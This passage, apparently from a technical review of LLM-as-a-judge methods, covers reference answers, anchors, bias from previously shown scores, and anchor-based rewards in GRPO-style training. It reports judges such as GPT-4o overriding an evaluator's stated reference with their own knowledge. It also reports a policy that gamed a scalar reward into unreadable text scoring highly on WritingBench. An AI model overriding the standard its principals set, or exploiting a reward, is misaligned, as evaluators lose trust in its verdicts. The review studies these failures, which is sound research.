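| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
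| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Shi and colleagues highlight Llama-3-8B's gain of 17.4 points, but 12.2 of those points came from the new prompt alone. Gemma-2-9B is a better example of what a reference can do, because the new prompt made no difference to it, and with a reference it matched Llama-3.1-70B, a model nearly eight times its size. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points from the reference, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.9.

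With references, the judges also agreed with each other more often. The average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. This sounds like a separate benefit, but more accurate judges agree more often anyway. If two judges each have accuracy p and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 61% when accuracy is 73.7% and 67% when it is 79.1%, so better accuracy alone could account for a rise of about this size. Judges that rely on the same reference may also agree because they share its faults.

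GPT-4o gained little from references that it wrote itself. Its average accuracy over the five datasets was 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. Shi and colleagues improved some of the references for LLMBar-Adversarial by hand to test whether better references would help strong judges. The table gives accuracy on that dataset.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval, GPT-4o's references | RefEval, some references edited by hand |
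|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |

Shi and colleagues call these references human-written, but GPT-4o wrote them and one of the researchers edited those for only 23 of the 319 pairs, without seeing the candidates or the human labels. The 23 pairs were chosen at random from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the edits could correct its verdicts but could hardly make them worse. Its gain of 1.6 points is about five pairs. The similar gains for the other three judges are better evidence that the edits helped. However, the researchers needed the human labels to find GPT-4o's errors, and an evaluator without labels would have to check every reference.

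References also improved pointwise scoring, where the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 and the higher-scored answer counted as its choice. Average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for the eleven open judges and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The baseline was an adapted version of LLMBar's prompt, so these gains again combine the effects of the reference and the new instructions. Even with a reference, the open judges were less accurate when scoring answers than when comparing them (73.6% against 79.1%), perhaps partly because of tied scores.

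### References that the judge writes itself

An evaluator without a stronger model or experts can ask the judge to answer each prompt before showing it any candidates, as Zheng and colleagues did. With LLMBar's prompt, the eleven open judges averaged 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with their own and 74.0% with GPT-4o's. The two largest judges did at least as well with their own references (82.9%) as with GPT-4o's (82.6%). For judges of that size, most of the benefit seems to come from answering the prompt before reading the candidates.

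A self-written reference makes the judge's verdicts depend on its own ability to answer. Suppose each question has one correct answer, the judge gets 80% of the questions right, and it trusts its reference completely. Whenever its reference is right, so is its verdict. Whenever its reference is wrong, it rejects every correct candidate, and it rejects an incorrect candidate unless the two made the same mistake. If 60% of the candidates are correct, whether or not the judge's own answer is, and a wrong candidate repeats the judge's mistake a quarter of the time, the judge's accuracy is

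0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 86%

If the judge answers only 40% of the questions correctly, its accuracy falls to

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 58%

It would then do slightly better by accepting every answer, which would be right 60% of the time.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence. For each question, they recorded whether the judge could answer it (G), whether the judge marked another model's answer correctly (J) and whether that answer was in fact correct (A). The last matters because judges tend to accept answers, so they look competent whenever the answers are good. The researchers removed its influence with a partial correlation:

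r(G, J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

A partial correlation near zero means that being able to answer a question hardly helps the judge to mark it. When the judge reasoned step by step without a reference, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 reported combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5. When the judge used its own answer as the reference, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

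The higher correlation makes it easier to choose a judge, because a model's accuracy on the task then predicts how well it will mark other models' answers. It doesn't by itself mean better marking, since the correlation would also rise if a reference only made the judge worse on questions it can't answer. On MMLU-Pro, self-written references beat step-by-step reasoning for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ between datasets.

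### References from other models

A reference from another model is most useful when that model is better at the task than the judge. Shi and colleagues also tried references from Mistral-Nemo-12B and Tulu-2-7B, which are weaker than GPT-4o. The table gives the judges' average accuracy with RefEval on four of the datasets, leaving out HREF.

| Writer of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
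|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |

Llama-3.1-70B gained almost nothing from references written by Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.1 points from them, nearly the 2.5 it gained from GPT-4o's. A small judge may benefit from any reasonable example, or from the added instructions in the RefEval prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, differences of a point or less are too small to rank the models that wrote the references.

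Judges were also more accurate with references from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 than with no reference. Shi and colleagues then had the judges decide each pair several times, each time with a different model's reference, and took the majority verdict. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five, so using three references instead of one tripled the number of judgements for a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

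### Human references and the kind of task

Experts' references are most valuable for questions that the judge can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases using 160 questions written by experts in business and finance, and compared judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts on 1,200 answers. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves. References written by experts removed most of this difference. When the judge can't answer a question, a reference it writes itself is least reliable, and a stronger model's reference helps only if that model knows the answer.

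The benefit of a human reference also depends on how many different answers would be good. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score texts on four tasks with and without a human-written reference. They also tried an adapted reference, which a model produces by revising the candidate answer according to the instruction and the judging criteria. The table gives Kendall's tau between GPT-4's scores and human ratings.

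| Task | No reference | Human reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from Chinese to English | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Summarising | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Turning data into sentences | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story writing | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

Human references helped most in translation, where good versions of a sentence have much in common. They made almost no difference when the task was to turn data into sentences, probably because GPT-4 could check the sentences against the data without a reference. They made judgments of stories worse, since a good story need not resemble the one a person wrote. This harm was greater for a smaller judge, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for judging, whose tau on stories fell from 0.257 to 0.088 when it was given a human reference.

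A similar pattern appeared when GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and used its own answer as the reference. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.9% on LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction better than the other. It hardly changed on MT-Bench (81.2% and 81.5%), and it fell from 70.9% to 67.7% on AlpacaFarm's more open-ended instructions. On MT-Bench, the reference helped more when it was more similar to the answers being judged.

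### References adapted to the candidate

That last result is the reason for adapting the reference. A revised version of the candidate's own answer keeps its plot, structure or approach, so the judge can focus on what the revision had to correct. When the judge compares two answers, the method picks one at random to revise and shows the reviser the other as guidance. With GPT-4 as both reviser and judge, switching from no reference to an adapted one raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.0% on MT-Bench, from 70.9% to 72.9% on AlpacaFarm and from 72.6% to 79.0% on LLMBar. GPT-4's ordinary answer was the better reference only on LLMBar, by 0.9 points. The judge without a reference still did worse than the adapted-reference method when Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave it more computation.

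An evaluator can write a fixed reference once per prompt and use it for every candidate, but an adapted reference has to be revised for each one. With 22 models and 750 prompts, pointwise scoring requires 16,500 revisions, and candidates are judged against different standards. If the reviser overlooks an error in a candidate's answer, it will copy the error into the reference and make the answer look correct. The method therefore suits open-ended writing better than questions with definite answers, for which a checked fixed reference takes less work and is safer.

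Shi, Lin and Zhang and their colleagues all used judges from the first half of 2025 or earlier. A judge from late 2026 would probably gain little from GPT-4o's references, since Llama-3.1-70B gained little from them. It could still benefit from expert references on specialised or obscure facts, such as those in the SimpleQA questions that o3 often got wrong in Remeli and Hardt's tests.

### Using a reference answer and an anchor together

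An evaluator can show the judge a reference answer alongside the candidate and the anchor, as Chiang and colleagues did in the benchmark they built from Chatbot Arena prompts. This adds little cost. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to write 60,000 references. At that rate, references for 750 prompts would cost around 50 cents, compared with $315 for judging 22 models against one anchor. Each judgement also costs a little more because the prompt is longer.

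The reference must be a different text from the anchor. A prompt like RefEval instructs the judge to favour the answer that matches the reference more closely, so an anchor identical to the reference would win almost every comparison. If the same model writes both, they may still share a style and structure, which would raise the anchor's win rate and help any candidate that writes the same way. An evaluator can reduce this risk by taking the reference from a person or a model outside the anchor's family, and can check for the bias by judging a few prompts with and without the reference. If the reference raises the anchor's win rate on open-ended prompts but not on those with definite answers, the judge is probably rewarding resemblance to the reference, and the evaluator should use references only for prompts with definite answers.

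## When the reference answer is wrong or too narrow

A judge can misuse a reference answer by ignoring it when it contradicts what the judge learned in training, or by following it so closely that the judge marks down good answers that differ from it.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge ignoring the reference. The question was "who is mowgli's main enemy in the jungle book", and the researchers replaced the correct reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an actor. The candidate answer was also "Bing Russell", but GPT-4o marked it incorrect on the grounds that the answer should be Shere Khan.

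A reference translation can add a detail that the source doesn't contain. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) includes the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which doesn't make clear whose proposal it was. Suppose the human translator's wording makes it Mohan's, while the candidate translation keeps the ambiguity. The candidate is more faithful to the original, but a judge that follows the reference closely will mark it down for leaving out a detail.

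### Replacing correct references with wrong ones

Lee and colleagues took questions from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so one person's name might replace another's. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake a person might make. GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement.

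Each question therefore gave four combinations of reference and candidate. The judges' instructions defined a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference. The table shows how often three of the 13 judges each gave the right verdict by that definition, with random swaps on NQ-Open.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
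| Original | Agrees with original | correct | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Original | Agrees with replacement | incorrect | 98.5% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Replacement | Agrees with original | incorrect | 91.7% | 70.7% | 92.6% |
| Replacement | Agrees with replacement | correct | 26.8% | 96.2% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o overrode wrong references by rejecting almost three-quarters of the answers that matched them. The small Qwen model accepted those answers, but it also overrode the references by accepting many true answers that contradicted them.

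The next table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced the original references.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
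| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

On SciQ, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to about 50%, no better than chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem. That is true of model size, since Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem may be much smaller for newer judges.

### Why judges override the reference

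Lee and colleagues blame the judge's own knowledge, and several of their results support this. Judges overrode the reference more often when the replacement was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. They also overrode it more often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations for verdicts that became wrong when it reasoned first, and in all 50 it appealed to outside knowledge.

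In another test, Lee and colleagues used only questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, and replaced the reference with the judge's wrong answer. The swap barely reduced accuracy on NQ-Open, which they take as evidence that judges follow a reference they agree with. But the original reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, and the judge followed it about equally well. So a contradiction alone is not enough to make a judge override the reference. The judge probably also has to be confident of its own answer or find the reference absurd, which would explain why random swaps reduced accuracy more than plausible ones.

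### Prompts that did not solve the problem

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table gives the fall in accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Order to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
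| Reasoning several times, then a majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 |

A direct order helped most with random swaps, but two-thirds of the drop remained. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but worsened results for random swaps on three of the four datasets, apparently because it let GPT-4o recall the true answer and argue from it. An evaluator with such a judge would do better to replace the judge than to keep rewriting the prompt.

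### When a judge should obey a wrong reference

In this test, a judge succeeds if it accepts "Bing Russell", although the answer is false. Lee and colleagues defend this standard because the evaluator, not the judge, decides what counts as correct. Facts change after a judge's training ends, answers can differ between countries, and some datasets deliberately describe an imaginary world. If the judge sometimes replaces the reference with its own answer, the evaluator can't tell which of the two the score was based on.

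A judge should follow the reference when the references are more reliable than its own answers. Suppose 95% of the references are correct and the judge can answer 90% of the questions correctly. The judge will grade against a wrong answer on 5% of questions if it always follows the reference, and on 10% if it always uses its own answer. If it could answer 98% correctly, its own answers would be the better standard. Even then, having the judge report the disagreement and letting a person correct the reference is safer, because the correction then applies to every candidate.

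Wrong references can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 5% of references are wrong and the judge always follows the reference. Model A answers 90% of all questions correctly, including every question with a wrong reference, so it scores 85%. Model B answers only 88% correctly but repeats the reference's mistake on every question with a wrong reference, so it scores 93%. Such a reversal is most likely when a model related to B wrote the references.

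### Translation references and the style they reward

Researchers have studied narrow references longest in machine translation. Human translators often keep the word order and phrasing of the original, which produces a slightly unnatural style known as translationese. A metric that compares translations with such a reference will give higher scores to systems that write the same way.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell tested this on English-to-German news translation in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020). They asked linguists to paraphrase the standard German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They used BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, to score three versions of a translation system against both the original and paraphrased references. One version was trained only on existing translations. Another added a step that rewrote the output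 to sound more natural, and the last was also trained on German text that a machine had translated into English.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The standard reference put the worst system first, while the paraphrase put all three in the order people preferred. The paraphrase scores differ by only 0.2 points, so the correct order could be partly luck. Better evidence comes from a larger test of 22 systems entered in a 2019 competition. Switching to paraphrased references raised Kendall's tau with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79, which puts about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order. Facebook's system, which people rated highest, rose from sixth to first among the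 top seven.

The matched phrases help explain the improvement. When Facebook's output was compared with the standard references, the most frequent match of four words or punctuation marks was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. When it was compared with the paraphrased references, frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and other phrases that carry the content of the news.

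These systems and BLEU are now outdated. A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would miss, so the reference's wording should affect its marks less. But it can still treat one author's choices as requirements, which may be why human references worsened GPT-4's marks for stories.

### Several references for each item

Adding references to allow for more good answers doesn't always work. Freitag and colleagues obtained a second standard translation of every sentence and let BLEU match phrases from either one. BLEU's correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.75, between the values for the two translations used separately (0.72 and 0.76). The two translations had much the same style, so the second covered few new ways of writing the sentence. Using two paraphrases also did no better than using the best one alone.

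The references that people rated most accurate weren't the best ones to measure against. Raters gave the second standard translation 86.7 out of 100 and the paraphrase of the original reference 81.8, but measuring against the paraphrase produced a slightly better ranking of the systems.

*BLEUBERI* (2025) reports a different result for ordinary chatbot instructions. BLEU agreed better with human preferences as the researchers added references written by language models, especially powerful ones. The two findings are compatible because the variety of references seems to matter more than their number. Answers to open-ended instructions vary far more than translations of a news sentence, so another reference is more likely to cover something new.

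### Judging a translation without the original

Translation metrics and judges are often given only the candidate and the reference. Gain and colleagues object that this measures agreement between two texts in the target language, not translation quality. A translation is adequate if it preserves the meaning of the original, and the reference is one person's attempt to do that. Without the original, a judge can't tell when a translator has added a detail or when the candidate and the reference share a mistake.

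Giving a metric the original sentence as well as the reference may not be enough. Gain and colleagues tested three metrics that receive the original, the translation and the reference. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated sentence. If a metric mainly checked the translation against the original, replacing the original should have lowered the score more than replacing the reference.

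| Metric | Worsening after replacing the original | Worsening after replacing the reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.042 | 0.435 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.408 | 0.610 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 9.2 | 12.4 | 1.3 |

All three metrics depended more on the reference over the 6,902 examples. For MetricX, this was true only of translations into English, and the two replacements did about equal damage for translations out of English. The test shows which input dominates a score, but it can't show how many points a valid alternative would lose, because an unrelated sentence is a much harsher replacement than another good translation.

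Some evidence also favours leaving the original out. In experiments from 2024 that Gain and colleagues discuss, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked translation systems with 89.1% accuracy from the reference alone and 87.6% when it also saw the original. They reply that this reveals a weakness in comparing texts across languages, and that evaluators shouldn't make it a rule to leave the original out. They are right when evaluators want to claim that a translation is faithful. But a judge that sees only the reference may be good enough for a rough ranking of systems, particularly if it reads the original language badly.

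The same argument applies outside translation. A judge marking a summary needs to see the original article, because a reference summary leaves out facts that another good summary might include. Gain and colleagues suggest having the judge compare the candidate with the original before it sees the reference, but they have not tested this.

### Scores shown alongside the material

A judge's prompt sometimes includes a score, such as an answer's mark from an earlier round or the mark attached to a reference, and this score can also influence the verdict.

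In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The judge saw a text either with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note giving an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose the previous score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about quality.

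| Judge | Change in score with attempt number and previous score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 |

Only the last change is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 22 percentage points fewer answers, and GPT-4.1 14 points fewer. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason first increased the fall on one summary from 0.43 to 0.63, and telling it to ignore the history left the fall at 0.46.

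The previous scores were always failing marks, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise the verdict. The attempt number also appeared only in the condition with a score, which may explain part of the effect. In a separate test on 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the labels when it saw no history but only 11% when it saw the wrong label with the same kind of note. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

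In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the candidate answer a similar score. A reference labelled 5 did not have this effect, and it produced the closest agreement with human scores.

This doesn't prove that the number itself influenced the judges. Models had written the lower-scored references to be worse, so the label and the text quality changed together. Giving the same text different labels would separate the two. Until then, an evaluator who shows only one reference should use a full-mark answer.

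### Checking the references

An evaluator can begin by checking a random sample of references by hand. If a sample of 100 has no errors, the error rate for the whole set is probably below 3%. If five are wrong, the rate for the set could be from about 2% to 11%, and the evaluator should look for other errors in the set.

The judge can help find wrong references by answering every question without seeing the reference. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 5% of the references are wrong, and the judge answers 90% of the questions correctly. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the errors in the references, the judge will be wrong on about 95 questions with a correct reference and right on about 45 with a wrong one. A person who checks these 140 disagreements will find about 45 of the 50 wrong references. The method works poorly if the judge also wrote the references, because it may repeat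 its own mistakes.

For prompts with several good answers, the evaluator should collect references that take different approaches, from different people or models, and tell the judge that each is one of several acceptable answers. The evaluator should also check every added reference. If each has a 5% chance of containing an error, three independent references have a 14% chance of containing at least one. A judge that accepts a match with any of them will then accept more wrong answers.

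To find out how much the verdicts depend on one author's choices, the evaluator can replace the reference with an equally good one:

1. Draw about 100 prompts and obtain a second reference for each from another writer. Have someone who hasn't seen the candidates confirm that both are equally good.
2. Judge the same candidates with each reference and count the share of verdicts that differ.
3. Repeat the judging with the original reference to measure how often verdicts change anyway.

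If 18% of verdicts change with the new reference and 6% change on a rerun with the reference unchanged, the new reference probably caused most of the changes. The evaluator should also check whether the changes favour particular models, since changes in both directions may leave the ranking the same.

Li and colleagues use the same measure, which they call the flip rate, to compare scores with and without a full-mark reference. GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores when given the reference. The reference made the scores more accurate, so the high flip rate was not a fault. A high flip rate is a warning sign only when the two references being compared are equally good.

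A suitable judge gives nearly the same verdicts when one good reference is swapped for another. A judge that ignores the reference would also pass this test, so the evaluator needs to replace some correct references with plausible wrong ones, as Lee and colleagues did, and confirm that the verdicts change.

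## Using an anchor to reward sampled answers in training

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For open-ended prompts, a judge supplies the reward. If the judge compares answers in pairs, the developer, like an evaluator, can have it compare every pair or compare each answer with an anchor. The number of comparisons matters more in training because the judge has to make a new set at every step. With 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, comparing every pair takes 15,360 judgements per step, while using one of the 16 answers as the anchor takes 1,920.

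### From rewards to a training signal

Many of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which says how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

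Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each step and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

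Suppose a model samples eight answers and a perfectly consistent judge would rank them from 1 (best) to 8. The developer picks one as the anchor, gives each of the other seven a reward of 1 if it beats the anchor or 0 if it loses, and leaves the anchor out of the update. The table compares the advantages under two choices of anchor with the advantages when the judge compares every pair and each answer's reward is its number of wins.

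| Rank of the answer | Anchor ranked 4th | Anchor ranked 2nd | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 2.45 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.15 | (anchor) | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.15 | −0.41 | 0.65 |
| 4 | (anchor) | −0.41 | 0.22 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| 6 | −0.87 | −0.41 | −0.65 |
| 7 | −0.87 | −0.41 | −1.09 |
| 8 | −0.87 | −0.41 | −1.53 |

Training discourages the third-best answer exactly as much as the worst one when the second-best answer is the anchor, because both lose to it. If the anchor is the best answer, the other seven all lose and get the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

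If k of the seven beat the anchor, the comparison separates k(7 − k) of the 21 pairs among them. From the best-ranked anchor to the worst, the eight possible anchors separate 0, 6, 10, 12, 12, 10, 6 and 0 pairs, so an anchor picked at random separates 7 on average, or one third. This is the same quantity as an anchor's informativeness in evaluation, but a poor anchor does less lasting harm in training, because a random anchor changes each time while a benchmark keeps its anchor for every prompt. An answer's average reward over the seven anchors it could face is its share of wins against the rest of the group, so the random-anchor reward equals the all-pairs reward on average but is noisier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this slightly, because it gives a lone winner an unusually large advantage.

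### A random member of the group

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used this kind of anchor to train models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They call the algorithm Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, or BRPO:

1. Sample a group of answers (16, in the example they give) and pick one at random as the anchor.
2. Have a judge compare every answer with the anchor and give both a score from 0 to 10.
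3. Give an answer +1 if it outscores the anchor, in every vote if there are several, and −1 otherwise.
4. Discard the prompt if the absolute value of the group's average reward exceeds 0.6.
5. Use the remaining +1s and −1s directly as advantages, without subtracting the mean.

Jia and colleagues omit the subtraction because a random member should win about as often as it loses, which makes the expected advantage zero. Under their formula, the expected advantage is slightly negative, because the anchor ties with itself and a tie counts as −1. More importantly, the average advantage for any one prompt can be far from zero. If the anchor is excellent, nearly every answer gets −1, and training pushes the model away from all of them, including the good ones. Step 4 removes such prompts. With 16 answers and a perfectly consistent judge, it would reject the four best and three worst of the 16 possible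 anchors, and so discard nearly half the prompts.

BRPO raised the average score of Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training, from 1.23 to 3.84 on an in-house set of 211 writing prompts. Training the same model with GRPO and a scalar reward model, which scores each answer on its own, raised it to 2.83. On the public WritingBench, the model trained on scalar rewards scored higher, at 8.87 against 8.29 for BRPO. But its answers had degenerated into largely unreadable text, so its higher score points to a problem with WritingBench's scoring. The BRPO model's answers were about a third shorter and contained far less text explaining how well they met the request (an average length of 58, against 417).

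This result is surprising because the pairwise judge was the less accurate of the two reward models. On held-out pairs of creative texts, it agreed with human preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. Accuracy on ordinary answers evidently doesn't show how reliable a judge will be once a model is trained to produce answers that it scores highly. However, the two training runs differed in the judge, the algorithm and the form of the reward, so the result can't be attributed to the anchor alone.

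Results were less dramatic in human evaluations of a second model, which was trained with BRPO from a version that had already learned from example answers. On 166 prompts, people preferred the BRPO model to its starting version 47 times, preferred the starting version 13 times and saw no difference 106 times. They also compared it with a model trained from the same starting version using the scalar reward model. They preferred the BRPO model 28 times and the other model 18 times, with 120 ties, a lead that could easily be chance.

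A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of comparing. In Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Open Rubric System*, the judge first lists how an answer differs from the anchor, turns the differences into weighted criteria, and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each. The reward is the weighted average of these verdicts plus points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Unlike BRPO's +1 and −1, such a reward can also separate two answers that both beat the anchor. The researchers trained one model three times with the same data:

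| Source of the reward | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.4 |
| Criteria applied to each answer singly | 69.4 |
| Criteria applied to each answer and an anchor | 71.3 |

Comparing with an anchor added 1.9 points to the average. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which rose by 5 points. EQ-Bench fell by 0.4 points.

The judge also has to tell apart the answers that the model in training writes. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge, using problems whose answers could be checked, then used its comparisons of several answers as rewards for another model. A judge trained on answers from the model it would reward gave better results than one trained on other models' answers. It also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger judge that was given only instructions.

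### The model's most likely answer, or several older ones

Instead of a random sample, the developer can use the answer that the model produces by greedy decoding, taking the most probable next word at every step. This is usually close to the model's single most likely answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe this as the usual way to obtain rewards from a pairwise judge. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the sampled answer being better than the greedy one. Judges that reason before giving a verdict usually assign probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a single anchor again splits the group of sampled answers into two clusters, even though a probability can in principle make finer distinctions than a win or a loss.

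They tested two replacements. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and an answer's reward is its number of wins. If the verdicts form a cycle, the algorithm settles pairs in order of their voting margin and drops any verdict that contradicts those already settled. In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each answer with several anchors, which a fixed older version of the model wrote before training, and the answer's reward is the number of anchors it beats. With eight anchors, the reward can take nine values instead of two.

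The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a judge of the same size and eight sampled answers per prompt. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems with checkable answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% | – |
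| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating the greedy answer | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins over the rest of the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins over eight fixed anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins over eight fixed anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

Both replacements beat the single greedy anchor on all three tests. The mathematics results matter most, because a judge's preference for a particular style cannot have raised them. The two replacements differ by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which is well within sampling error.

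Wang, Zhu and colleagues credit the gain to using rankings instead of probabilities, but variety among the opponents is probably just as important. In a further test with a smaller judge, they gave the greedy-anchor method as many judge calls as the ranking methods. It reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval when they took a majority vote of the repeated verdicts and 30.1% when they averaged the probabilities, compared with about 36% for either ranking method. Asking about the same opponent again makes one comparison more reliable, but it can't separate two answers that both beat that opponent. Adding anchors helped, but eight or 16 gave most of the improvement, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly.

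Anchors reduce the number of judgements needed to rank m answers only when the number of anchors, n, is below (m − 1)/2. Comparing every answer with every anchor takes m × n judgements, while comparing all pairs of answers takes m(m − 1)/2. With eight answers and eight anchors, as in the table, the anchors need 64 judgements and all pairs need only 28. The anchored run was still faster, so something other than the number of judgements must explain the training times. With a larger group of 64 answers, eight anchors need 512 judgements and all pairs need 2,016.

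### A selected answer from the starting model

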